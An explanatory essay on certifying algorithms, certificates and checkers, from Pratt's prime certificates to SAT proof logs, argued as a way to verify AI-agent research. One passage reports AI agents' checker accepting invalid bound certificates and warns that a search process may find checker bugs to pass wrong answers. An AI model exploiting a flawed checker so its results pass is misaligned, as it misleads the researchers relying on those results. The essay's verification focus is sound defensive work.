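# Certifying algorithms and checkable certificates for AI research results

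## Answers that come with evidence a simple program can check

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with extra data that a much simpler program can use to confirm that the answer is right. Programmers use such algorithms to guard against bugs in their own software. Similarly, a research result such as a theorem, a bound or a measured score can come with data that let a reader confirm it without trusting whoever produced it, provided that someone can find suitable data.

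The number 8,633 is composite, which means that it has divisors other than 1 and itself. Someone who looks for one by trying the primes in order will fail twenty-three times, from 2 up to 83, before reaching 89. Checking the equation 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes only one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them widens quickly as numbers grow. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, describes a 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society at which Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite. Cole had spent "three years of Sundays" finding the factors. He presented them in a few minutes at a blackboard, where he silently worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 and then 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

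Cole was the *producer*, the person, program or AI agent that delivers a result and that nobody has to trust. His two factors were the *certificate*, the data delivered with a result that lets a *checker* confirm it. The checker is the simple program that uses the certificate to accept or reject the result. Cole's checker in 1903 was an audience that could multiply. Writers on algorithms often call a certificate a "witness". McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) use both words in *Certifying Algorithms*, the standard survey of the subject, and stress how little a user has to understand. The user must see why a pair of factors proves a number composite, but need not know why every composite number has such a pair or how the producer found it, which in Cole's case could have been by guessing.

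The checker tests the *specification*, a precise statement of the result. For compositeness, the specification is that n is the product of two whole numbers, both larger than 1. The condition that both be larger than 1 is easy to forget, but without it a checker would certify every number as composite, including primes such as 8,641, which equals 1 × 8,641. McConnell and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with sorting. A checker that confirms only that the output list is in order would pass a program that always returned an empty list, so it must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input.

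The specification belongs to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to be trustworthy. In the factoring example, the trusted base also includes the multiplication routine, the compiler that turned the checker into machine code, and the few lines that read the input. If those lines misread 8,633, any fact the checker confirms will be about the wrong number. The producer's program is outside the trusted base, however long and complicated it is.

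### Two ways for a checker to fail

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false result. A certificate scheme is *complete* if every true result has a certificate that the checker accepts. With its condition in place, the factor checker is sound and its scheme is complete. If a programmer allowed only six digits for each factor, the checker would still be sound, but the scheme would no longer be complete. Cole's factors have nine and twelve digits, so the checker would reject a true result. This is only an inconvenience, because the user knows that the result is unconfirmed and can look for another way to confirm it.

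An unsound checker does more damage, because it can let false results through without giving the user any sign that something is wrong. Once people learn that it can accept a bad certificate, they also have to doubt every result it has accepted, including the true ones, until someone fixes the checker and rechecks them all.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes work by groups of AI coding agents across whole fields of optimization and physical science. The agents built a program that computes lower bounds for a hard class of optimization problems and writes a certificate for each bound. They reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Another agent then audited the checker and found that it accepted invalid steps, because it did not enforce some conditions on domains and curvature and let through inferences in exact arithmetic that were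 off by up to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. When the agents repaired the pipeline and rechecked the old records, 188 bounds survived and 81 no longer had valid certificates. A fresh run later certified 203 problems.

The justifications for the withdrawn bounds were invalid, but nobody showed that any of the bounds were false. As McConnell and colleagues point out, when a checker rejects an output, the user cannot tell whether the answer is wrong or only the certificate. Someone who offers 87 × 99 as proof that 8,633 is composite has made an arithmetical mistake, but 8,633 is still composite. The user learns even less from a missing certificate. Nobody could give the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 before Cole, even though the number is composite.

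A checker can return only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and "not confirmed" does not mean that the claim is false. Proving that a number is not composite, for example, requires a certificate that it is prime.

### One example, or every case

That second certificate looks much harder to find. "8,633 is composite" is an *existential claim*, meaning that something with a stated property exists, in this case a divisor, so one example proves it. No single example can prove "8,641 is prime", which is a *universal claim* that every number from 2 to 8,640 fails to divide 8,641. A list of failed divisions would be enough for a number this small, but no computer could store the list for a prime of a hundred digits.

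Pratt showed that every prime nevertheless has a short certificate. One of his own small examples is 47. The certificate consists of the number 5 and the factorization 46 = 2 × 23, and the checker does three calculations, each time keeping only the remainder on division by 47:

- 5⁴⁶ leaves remainder 1;
- 5²³ leaves remainder 46, which is not 1;
- 5² leaves remainder 25, which is not 1.

The smallest power of 5 that leaves remainder 1 must have an exponent that divides 46. The second and third calculations rule out every divisor of 46 except 46 itself, so the first 46 powers of 5 leave 46 different remainders, which can only be the numbers from 1 to 46 in some order. Multiplying any of these numbers by a suitable power of 5 gives remainder 1 again, which would be impossible if the number shared a factor greater than 1 with 47. So no number from 1 to 46 shares such a factor with 47, which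 proves that 47 is prime without the checker having to try any divisors.

The argument assumes that 2 and 23 are prime, and a producer could exploit this kind of assumption. To pass off 85, which is 5 × 17, as prime, a producer might offer the number 4 and present 84 = 6 × 14 as if 6 and 14 were primes. The remainders would meet the requirements, since 4⁸⁴ leaves 1, while 4¹⁴ and 4⁶ both leave 16. A checker that did not check that the factors were prime would accept 85. Pratt's certificates close this gap by including a certificate for each prime factor, so the one for 47 contains one for 23, which rests on 22 = 2 × 11, and so on down to 2. Pratt proved that the system is sound and complete, and that a prime p never needs more than about 4 log₂ p lines. His certificate for 474,397,531 has 23 lines, whereas trial division would have to rule out every possible factor up to 21,780.

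A universal claim can therefore have a short certificate, but someone has to find its form. The form for composite numbers follows directly from their definition, while the form for primes came from a theorem about remainders, through a primality test that the mathematician D. H. Lehmer published in 1927. About half a century later, Pratt turned that test into a system of certificates with a proven bound on their length. He wrote that almost no other kind of object was then known to have short proofs both for belonging and for not belonging to a class, with no known easy way to find those proofs. McConnell and colleagues have since counted more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but they also say that many problems still lack one and that devising a suitable certificate remains something of an art.

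### What a certificate costs, and who pays

People who say that certificates are cheap usually mean that they are cheap to check, which is one cost out of three.

Producing a certificate can take a great deal of computation. Pratt notes that one multiplication is enough to check that a number is composite, but finding the factors to multiply may take a long time. Sometimes producing the certificate takes more computation than finding the answer. To certify a large prime p by Pratt's method, the producer must factor p − 1, which for a prime of no special form is far harder than running a fast primality test.

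The scheme is useful because its certificates are quick to check. By Pratt's count, the exponentiations in a certificate for a hundred-digit prime take at most about 660,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

The remaining work is to establish that the checker and the specification are correct, and it is the easiest part to overlook. For ordinary algorithms this often takes little effort, because checkers are short. In LEDA, a software library of graph algorithms and geometry, the program that computes maximum matchings (the largest possible pairing-off of the points in a network) has 280 lines and its checker has 26. The program that tests whether a network can be drawn flat without crossings has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that an error goes unnoticed only if the program produces a wrong answer and the checker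 also misses the invalid certificate. This is less reassuring when the answers come from a search process that tries thousands of candidates and keeps whatever the checker accepts, since such a search may well find a bug in the checker that lets a wrong answer through.

Short code can still be wrong, as the episode of the 269 bounds suggests. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) records that one of its authors used to say checkers are simple enough to assume correct. The paper improves on this with a method for proving mathematically that a checker accepts exactly the valid certificates. For primes, *Pratt Certificate*, a development in the proof assistant Isabelle, proves that Pratt's rules are sound and complete. Isabelle is a program whose small core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. This work had to be done only once to cover every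 prime. Research results do not always allow such reuse, because each new theorem needs its own specification, and someone has to read that specification to see that it matches what its author meant.

### Rerunning the work, and asking a reviewer

The familiar alternative is to run the program again. This takes about as much computation as the first run. It catches hardware faults and misreported outputs, but it repeats the program's mistakes: if a bug makes a program report that 8,633 is prime, the second run will report the same. McConnell and colleagues consider using the full record of a computation as its certificate, and find it a poor one for much the same reason. A checker can easily confirm that the program followed the recorded steps, but to conclude that the output is correct, the user would still have to prove the program correct, which certificates are meant to make unnecessary.

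A reader who doubts a peer reviewer's approval can only review the work again, while anyone can run a program that checks a certificate. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarize evidence that human reviewers miss most of the errors experimenters plant in manuscripts and agree only weakly with one another. AI reviewers are cheap and don't tire, but models built on similar data tend to miss the same errors, and a panel of nine can be worth about two independent votes.

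A checker settles only whether a certificate is valid. A reviewer can also ask whether the certificate proves the *claim*, meaning what the author says in words, and whether the claim answers the scientific question. Suppose an author announces a fast new method of factoring and attaches 89 × 97 = 8,633 as the certificate. The certificate is valid, but it proves that 8,633 is composite, and the claim was about speed. Even if the author proved that the method is fast on four-digit numbers, that would not answer the scientific question, because anyone who cares about factoring wants to know about numbers of several hundred digits.

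### Why AI agents make this pressing

Review has always been slow, but until recently producing research was slow too. AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with software tools and little supervision, have made production much faster. Gusev and Bernal Neira paid 800 dollars a month in subscriptions and within weeks had material for 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programmes. At three working days per item, which is their own guess and probably a low one, checking it all would take one person about 160 working days. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 two years earlier, that AI tools are helping to drive the increase, and that arXiv has limited how often authors may submit while it works out what to do. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a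 survey of systems that attempt a whole research project, identifies the open question as whether anyone can check an agent's result, and no longer whether the agent can complete the task. Other researchers and agents use unchecked results as premises, so an error in an early result passes into everything built on it. McConnell and colleagues describe how, in software made of certifying parts, the checker catches a wrong answer in the part that produced it, before any other part can use it. A chain of research results could have the same protection wherever a result can carry a certificate.

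## How certifying algorithms build and check a certificate

McConnell and colleagues describe a certifying program as one that receives an input x and returns an output y with a certificate w. Its specification consists of a *precondition*, which x must meet before anyone can expect a correct answer, and a *postcondition*, which y must meet to be a correct answer for x. In the factoring example, x is 8,633, y is the answer "composite", and w is the pair 89 and 97. The precondition is that x is a whole number above 1, and the postcondition is that the answer is true.

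The checker takes x, y and w and tests a condition written W(x, y, w). For factors, W holds if both numbers in w are larger than 1 and their product is x. Someone has to prove the following once, for all inputs:

*If x meets the precondition and W(x, y, w) holds, then y meets the postcondition.*

A checker that tests W correctly is then sound for every input that meets the precondition. The proof doesn't depend on how the program found y or w. Completeness, the guarantee that every x has a valid w, needs a separate proof that is often much harder.

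McConnell and colleagues also require that W be trivial to test and that the implication have a simple proof. Either requirement is easy to meet without the other. The full record of a computation meets only the first. If W is the postcondition itself, the implication needs no proof, but the checker has to solve the original problem. They don't formally define "simple" and accept that whether an algorithm counts as certifying is partly a matter of taste.

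### Colouring a graph with two colours

A *graph* is a set of points and a set of edges, each joining two points. It is *bipartite* if someone can colour each point red or green so that every edge joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program that tests whether a graph is bipartite returns only yes or no, with nothing to help the user confirm the answer.

A certifying program can test whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with two colours so that the two ends of every edge differ. If the answer is yes, the program returns the colouring, and the checker confirms that each edge has ends of different colours. If the answer is no, the program returns an odd cycle, which is a closed route along an odd number of edges. Colours would have to alternate along the route, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours.

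In a small example, five points A, B, C, D and E form a ring, with edges AB, BC, CD, DE and EA. The program colours A red and works outwards, giving each uncoloured neighbour the opposite colour and noting which point the colour came from. B and E become green, then C becomes red because of B, and D becomes red because of E. The program then checks the edges and finds that both ends of CD are red. It follows its notes back from C through B to A, and from D through E to A. These two paths and the edge CD make a closed route of five edges, which is the certificate.

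This works on any connected graph. Two points of the same colour are either both an even number of steps from the start or both an odd number, so the two paths from the start to them have an even number of edges in total. Adding the clashing edge makes the total odd. If the ring had no edge CD, the same run would end with a valid colouring. The only extra work in either case is keeping the notes.

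### The greatest common divisor

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides both 252 and 198 by taking remainders: 252, 198, 54, 36, 18, 0. The last one before zero, 18, is the answer. The extended version of the algorithm also keeps track of how each remainder comes from the two inputs:

- 54 = 252 − 198
- 36 = 198 − 3·54 = 4·198 − 3·252
- 18 = 54 − 36 = 4·252 − 5·198

The certificate is the pair 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both inputs (252 = 14·18 and 198 = 11·18) and that 4·252 − 5·198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18.

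The divisions show that 18 is a common divisor of 252 and 198. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4·252 − 5·198, which is 18. The checker needs both tests. It would accept 6, a common divisor but not the largest, if it checked only the divisions, and it would accept 36, which equals 8·252 − 10·198 but does not divide 198, if it checked only the equation.

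### The largest matching, and duality

A *matching* is a set of edges in which no two share a point. In the ring of five, AB and CD form a matching of size 2 and leave E unmatched. A checker can easily confirm that these edges form a matching, but the certificate has to prove that no matching is larger.

For this the mathematician Jack Edmonds introduced the *odd-set cover* in 1965. It gives every point a label 0, 1, 2 and so on, such that each edge either has an end with label 1 or has the same label, 2 or higher, at both ends. Write n₁ for the number of points with label 1, n₂ for the number with label 2, and so on. Then no matching has more edges than

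n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof takes two steps. Matching edges that have an end with label 1 each use up a different such point, so there are at most n₁ of them. Every other matching edge has the same label i at both ends and uses up two points with that label, so there are at most ⌊nᵢ/2⌋ of these for each i.

If all five points in the ring have the label 2, every edge meets the condition. Then n₁ is 0 and n₂ is 5, so the bound is ⌊5/2⌋ = 2. The matching AB, CD reaches this bound, so it is as large as possible.

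This is clear without labels, since three edges would need six points. McConnell and colleagues give a less obvious case, a graph of twelve points with a matching of five edges. Two points are left over, so counting points can't rule out a sixth edge. Four points have the label 1 and three have the label 2, so no matching can have more than 4 + ⌊3/2⌋ = 5 edges. Edmonds proved that every graph has a cover whose bound equals the size of its largest matching. That proof is difficult, but a user doesn't need it to trust a particular answer.

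Odd-set covers are a case of *linear-programming duality*. A linear program is the problem of maximizing a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. For the ring, each edge has a variable that is 1 if the edge is in the matching and 0 if not. At each point, the variables of the two edges that meet there add up to at most 1. Adding these five inequalities counts every edge twice, so twice the size of the matching is at most 5, and the size is at most 2.5.

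The bound came from multiplying each constraint by one half and adding the results. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is also a linear program, called the *dual*. Every solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the original problem, so if a solution of the original problem reaches that bound, both solutions are optimal. With these five constraints alone, the bound cannot fall below 2.5, because a linear program allows fractions and taking half of every edge gives 2.5. A matching contains only whole edges, so it can have at most two among any five points. Adding this constraint with multiplier 1 lowers the bound to 2. The label 2 on all five points represents this constraint.

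Duality gives certificates for many other problems, including shortest paths, network flows and minimum spanning trees. Solvers usually calculate with rounded numbers, so the two values may not agree exactly. McConnell and colleagues describe a remedy that uses the solver's fast arithmetic only to identify which variables and constraints determine the optimum, then recomputes both solutions in exact fractions to certify the answer.

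### Inputs that break the precondition

The two-colouring program works on every graph, but many other programs give correct answers only for some inputs. McConnell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of certifying algorithm by how they handle the remaining inputs.

A *strongly certifying* algorithm halts on every input. Its certificate proves either that the output is correct or that the input broke the precondition, and the user can tell which. One example colours the points of a graph with at most five colours so that points joined by an edge always differ. Its precondition is that the graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing edges. Given any graph, the algorithm returns either such a colouring or a proof that the graph is not planar. Some non-planar graphs also have a five-colouring, which the algorithm may find, so a colouring doesn't prove that the graph is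 planar.

An algorithm that is merely *certifying* also halts on every input, but its certificate proves only that the output is correct *or* the precondition failed. For example, binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. If the number is 7, the algorithm may return "absent" with two neighbouring entries, 5 and 9, as the certificate. In a sorted list, 7 would have to be between them, but in an unsorted list it could be anywhere. The certificate therefore proves that 7 is absent or the list is unsorted, without showing which. Checking that the list is sorted would require reading all of it, which takes far longer than the search.

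A *weakly certifying* algorithm may run forever if the input breaks the precondition. Suppose a program tries random true-or-false values until it finds some that make a logical formula true. Those values certify that the formula can be true, but if no such values exist, the program never stops. A user who wants proof that a formula cannot be true needs a different certificate, such as the proof logs that modern solvers write.

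### How LEDA came to require certificates

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began the LEDA library in 1989 with conventional programs, which they tested extensively. In 1991 the library gained a planarity test. It used an algorithm by John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan that was well known to be correct, and the program had worked on a small number of test graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no crossing edges. They took some days to find the bug.

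The program had given a wrong answer without a certificate, and the researcher had a certificate for the correct answer. Mehlhorn and Näher decided that a program should justify each answer in a way its user can easily check. Mehlhorn later said they were the first to make this the design principle of a large library.

The planarity test needed two kinds of certificate. If a graph is planar, the program lists the edges around each point in anticlockwise order. The checker follows these lists to trace the border of every region and counts the regions. By Euler's formula, a connected graph has a drawing without crossings that matches these lists exactly when points + regions = edges + 2.

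If the graph is not planar, a theorem by Kazimierz Kuratowski guarantees that it contains one of two small graphs, possibly with extra points along the edges. One of them, K₅, has five points with an edge between every two. The program returns the small graph it found, and the checker confirms that the original graph contains it. To trust the answer, a user only needs to understand why the small graph cannot be planar. K₅ has 5 points and 10 edges, so by Euler's formula a planar drawing would have 7 regions. Each region has at least three edges on its border and each edge borders at most two regions, so 10 edges allow at most 6 regions.

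Certification made the planarity test slower. The first certifying version, in 1994, found the small graph by deleting edges as long as the rest remained non-planar. Its running time grew with the square of the graph's size, while the uncertified test took time proportional to the size. Mehlhorn and Näher later developed a certifying method that also took time proportional to the size, but a certifying planarity test still takes two to ten times as long as an ordinary one.

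Checkers made every run a test, because they work on any input. Previously, programmers could test only on inputs whose answers they already knew. Writing the checkers also exposed unstated assumptions. An early LEDA program for analysing graph connectivity assumed that every point had at least one edge, and Mehlhorn and Näher noticed this only when they designed its checker. A checker requires a rigorous definition of the problem, so trying to write a checker shows whether such a definition exists.

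### Earlier ways of checking programs

Gregory Sullivan and Gerald Masson proposed *certification trails* in 1990. In their scheme, a program leaves a trail of information as it runs that can be used to check whether it worked correctly. They applied this mainly to data structures, which answer a continuing stream of requests. Their method catches every error eventually, but not always immediately.

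Letting a checker catch errors late can save a lot of work. A priority queue, for example, stores items and returns the smallest on request. McConnell and colleagues describe a priority queue checker that catches errors late and adds, on average, a nearly constant amount of work per request. They also prove that a checker that catches every error immediately must make at least about (1/5)·n·log n comparisons for n items. That grows as fast as the work of the queue itself, so the checker would almost have to be a second priority queue.

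In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan started a theory of *program checking* for ordinary programs, which return no certificate. Their checker may call the program again on other inputs and compare the answers. With high probability, it must accept if the program is correct on all inputs and reject if the answer being checked is wrong. If that answer is right but the program errs on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject.

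Blum and other colleagues then showed that a program can sometimes correct itself in a similar way. If an addition program is right for most pairs of numbers, a user who wants to add x and y can pick a random number r, have the program compute x + r and y − r, and then have it add the results. The program does three random-looking additions instead of the original one, which it might get wrong.

McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan let a checker be any program that runs in reasonable time, however complicated, and then assume it is correct. Certifying algorithms require more of the producer, who has to supply a certificate, so that the checker can be short.

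### Checking with random numbers

Some results need no certificate if the user will accept a tiny chance of error. An old method taught in schools, which al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra, checks a multiplication by adding up the digits of each number until one digit is left. For 89 × 97 the digits are 8 and 7. Their product, 56, reduces to 2, and so does the correct answer, 8,633. But the wrong answer 8,363 would also pass, because the method misses every error that is a multiple of 9. If the user instead compares remainders after dividing by a randomly chosen prime rather than by 9, there is no fixed set of errors that always pass.

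Rūsiņš Freivalds applied random choice to matrices, which are square tables of numbers, in 1977. Suppose a program claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. To keep the argument short, let all entries be 0 or 1, and let 1 + 1 = 0. The checker does the following:

1. It picks a column x of n random zeros and ones.
2. It computes Bx, then A(Bx), and separately Cx.
3. It rejects if A(Bx) and Cx differ, and otherwise accepts.

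Multiplying a matrix by a column takes about n² multiplications, so a trial takes about 3n². The schoolbook method for computing AB takes n³, and even with the fastest known methods, the number of multiplications grows faster than n².

If C is correct, the checker always accepts. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a row with at least one 1. The possible columns x form pairs that differ only at the position of that 1, and in each pair, the row times x gives 0 for one column and 1 for the other. So at least half of all columns reveal the error, and a single trial misses it with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent trials all miss it with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. For n = 1,000, the twenty trials take about 60 million multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes a billion.

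This checker is not sound in the strict sense. The error bound holds only if the producer cannot predict the random columns, because a producer who knew them could build a wrong C that passes every trial. If a search process submits a million wrong products, one may well pass, so the user should run more trials, each of which at least halves the risk. Programmers use similar random tests to compare two programs that should compute the same function.

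The algorithm that produces an answer may also use random numbers. A *Monte Carlo* algorithm runs for a limited time and returns the right answer with a probability of, say, at least 3/4. McConnell and colleagues explain why such algorithms are hard to certify with a checker that never errs. If a certifying version and its checker were both as fast as the original algorithm, a user could rerun them until the checker accepted. This would take at most 4/3 runs on average, and the accepted answer would certainly be right. The result would be an algorithm that never errs and is about as fast on average, and for some problems nobody knows one. The remaining options are to prove the Monte Carlo program itself correct, which may be feasible because such programs are often short, or to use a checker that also has a small chance of error.

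### Whether every program can be certifying

McConnell and colleagues set out to prove that some programs cannot be made certifying without becoming much slower, and ended up proving nearly the opposite. They took the record of a computation and added what it lacks as a certificate, a proof that the program is correct. The certificate then has three parts:

- the text of the program;
- a formal proof that the program meets its specification on every input;
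- the record of this particular run.

The checker verifies the formal proof of the program's correctness with a proof-checking program, then follows the record of the program's steps. If both are valid, the output is correct. Recording the steps slows the program by at most a constant factor, so every deterministic program that accepts all inputs has a strongly certifying counterpart that is about as fast, provided a formal proof of its correctness is available.

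The paper calls this construction artificial, mainly because it requires a formal proof of the program, and people turn to certificates when such a proof is out of reach. The checker also has to retrace the whole run, so checking is not much less work than computing. And the producer has to reveal the program, which an ordinary certificate would let them keep secret. The theorem does give some encouragement to people looking for a certificate for a program they can prove correct, because they know that one exists, though they still have to find a natural one.

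Some colleagues thought the definition must be too generous and suggested limiting certificate length and checking time. McConnell and colleagues declined because a yes-or-no problem could then have a certifying algorithm only if both answers always had short certificates, and researchers have used certificates successfully on problems where nobody expects this. In 2014 Mehlhorn still believed the theorem ought to be false, but he had proved it for every definition he tried.

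The result is weaker for programs with a precondition. Given a correctness proof, they can always be made weakly certifying, but some cannot be made certifying. Consider a program that takes another program s and an input, runs s on that input and returns the result, with the precondition that s halts. A certifying version H would have to halt on every input and give the right result whenever s halts. If H existed, we could write a program P that takes a program text t, runs H on t with t as its input, and returns something different from H's result. P would always halt because H does, so H would have to give the right result for P running on its own text. But P would return something different from H's result in that case, so H cannot exist.

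### Proving a checker correct

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, by Eyad Alkassar, Mehlhorn and two co-authors, gives formal proofs for three LEDA-style checkers, which cover connected graphs, shortest paths and largest matchings.

They had to prove two things about each checker. The first was that its code always halts, and accepts exactly when W(x, y, w) holds. They rewrote the checkers in C and proved this with VCC, a tool that verifies C code using annotations in the program. The second was that W implies the postcondition, which for matchings is Edmonds's bound. They proved this in Isabelle, because it takes more mathematics than VCC handles well.

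The work revealed a mistake in LEDA's own matching checker, which did not test whether the edges of the matching belonged to the graph. For example, a graph might have only three edges, joining a point H to P, Q and R. Every edge uses H, so the largest matching has size 1. A faulty program could return HP and QR, although QR is not an edge, and label H and P with 1 and Q and R with 0. The two pairs share no point and the labels form a valid cover with a bound of 2, so a checker with this gap would accept 2 as the maximum.

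Verifying the checkers took far more text than writing them. The matching checker has 124 lines of C, and its annotations and proofs take up 823 lines. The three checkers averaged 6.7 lines of annotation and proof per line of code. One of the harder parts was proving that a sum could not exceed the largest number the computer can store, which was more difficult than proving that the code computed the right sum. The framework and its first example took several months, but a computer can now recheck all the proofs in little more than a minute.

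The authors proved that if their checker accepts an answer and the input meets the precondition, the answer is right. The user is responsible for the precondition. They did not prove that LEDA's matching program is correct or that it always finds a certificate. In this first version, they translated the definitions from VCC to Isabelle by hand and added each theorem proved in Isabelle to VCC as an axiom, so a translation error could have undermined the result. By 2014, Mehlhorn and other colleagues were doing both proofs in Isabelle, using AutoCorres to translate the C code. Mehlhorn said that users then need to trust only Isabelle's core. That is true of the proofs, but anyone who runs the checker still relies on the rest of the trusted base.

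## Certificates that no solution, or no better solution, exists

A *SAT solver* (short for "satisfiability") determines whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. It reports "satisfiable" if one does and "unsatisfiable" if none does. Trying random values can show that a formula is satisfiable, but not that it is unsatisfiable. Engineers use SAT solvers to check hardware and software designs, and mathematicians use them for problems that reduce to a huge but finite number of cases.

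When a solver answers "satisfiable", it also returns values for the variables, and a checker only has to put them into the formula. An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no values to check, and a formula with 100 variables has more than 10³⁰ possible assignments, too many to try. "Optimal" is also hard to check, because a user can confirm a solution's objective value but not that no other solution has a better one. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues cite well-documented cases of mature solvers getting such answers wrong in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*. For about a decade, the main track of the yearly SAT competition has therefore required solvers to log a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer.

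### Refuting four clauses

SAT solvers work on a list of *clauses*. Each clause joins variables or negated variables, called *literals*, with "or", and the formula is true if every clause is true. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small unsatisfiable example:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Each clause rules out one of the four ways to choose x and y, so none is left. For larger formulas, the certificate is a list of further clauses, each of which follows from the ones before it. The list ends with the *empty clause*, which has no literals and so can never be true.

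The checker confirms each new clause by *unit propagation*, the rule that if all literals but one in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. It assumes that every literal in the new clause is false and applies the rule repeatedly. If some clause then has only false literals, the assumption contradicts the existing clauses, so the new clause follows from them.

The four clauses need two steps:

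- Step 5 adds the clause x, with the hints 1 and 2. The checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes both literals in clause 2 false.
- Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hints 5, 3 and 4. There is nothing to assume. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and both literals in clause 4 are then false.

In the file format LRAT, with 1 for x and 2 for y, the whole certificate is:

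    5 1 0 1 2 0
    6 0 5 3 4 0

Each line gives the number of the new clause, its literals, a zero, the hints in the order the checker needs them, and another zero. Any values that satisfied the original clauses would also satisfy the empty clause, so no such values exist.

### What the hints save

An older format, DRAT, has no hints, so the same refutation is just the clause x followed by the empty clause. Logging is easy because the solver does little more than print each clause it learns, and Koops and colleagues estimate the overhead at perhaps less than 10% of solving time. But the checker has to search for the clauses that force a value. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues explain in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) that confirming a single new clause may take thousands of propagations. Fast DRAT checkers therefore need elaborate data structures to avoid scanning the whole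 formula each time.

An LRAT checker looks up the clauses named in the hints and does no searching, which makes it simple enough to prove correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did so in two proof assistants, Coq and ACL2. They got the hints from drat-trim, an unverified program that checks a DRAT proof and converts it to LRAT. A bug in drat-trim cannot make the verified checker accept a false result, because the verified checker tests the hinted proof against the original formula. On a proof with 68,667 added clauses, the ACL2 checker took less than 9 seconds, which was almost as fast as drat-trim's own checking and conversion, and the Coq checker took more than 8 minutes. Some newer solvers write the hints themselves.

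### A certificate of two petabytes

The hints make a certificate longer, and certificates for hard problems are already enormous. Issai Schur studied colourings of the whole numbers in which no equation a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour. Two colours are enough for the numbers 1 to 4, but not for 1 to 5. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, so 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, and can't be blue because 2 + 3 = 5.

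Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, showed that the numbers from 1 to 160 can be coloured with five colours so that no solution of a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour, and that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 161. Proving the first claim takes only one such colouring, which a computer can find in less than a minute. Proving that no colouring works for 161 took just over 14 years of processor time, which Heule spread over enough processors to finish in under three days.

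Heule first reduced the search by fixing the colour of some numbers. For example, he added a clause giving 1 the first colour. This clause doesn't follow from the formula, since 1 could have any of the five colours. But swapping colours turns any valid colouring into one where 1 has the first colour, so adding the clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. DRAT and LRAT allow such steps under the *resolution asymmetric tautology* (RAT) rule. Heule then split the problem into 10,330,615 cases. The certificate justifies the fixed colours, refutes every case and proves that the cases cover all possibilities.

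The refutations of the cases fill 0.88 petabytes in compressed DRAT and 2.18 petabytes in compressed LRAT. Producing the LRAT version took 20.5 years of processor time and the verified check took another 15.6, so confirming the result took about two and a half times as much computation as finding it. Each step is nearly as simple as the two in the example above, but there are trillions of them. An earlier result on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which concerns colourings that avoid a² + b² = c², has a proof of about 200 terabytes. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), verifying that proof took about 4 years of processor time.

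Heule did not verify the program that turns Schur's problem into clauses, because it needs only a dozen lines of C. Those lines are therefore part of the trusted base, and if they were wrong, the two-petabyte proof would be a valid refutation of a formula that does not encode Schur's problem.

Readers can rarely obtain certificates of this size. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the project page for the Pythagorean triples proof had a dead link to its archive of cases. The empty-hexagon theorem says that among any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, some six are the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Another group verified the solver's part of that theorem's proof without storing any of the certificates.

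Szeider's tool checks an LRAT certificate while the solver is writing it and produces a theorem in the proof assistant Lean. For the empty hexagon problem, it processed 174 terabytes of certificate data without storing any of it. Memory use depends on how many clauses are active at once, and stayed below 4 gigabytes for a certificate of about 500 gigabytes. On a much smaller certificate, the tool needed about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker in Szeider's comparison. Users must also trust Lean's compiler, because Lean accepts the compiled checker's result as an axiom. A sceptical reader still has to solve the whole problem again, because no certificate is stored.

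### Proving that nothing better exists

To certify an optimum, a solver needs a solution and a proof that no other solution is better. In a linear program, a solution to the dual provides the proof. When the variables must be whole numbers, there may be a gap between the dual bound and the optimum. For the ring of five points, the bound is 2.5 and the optimum is 2.

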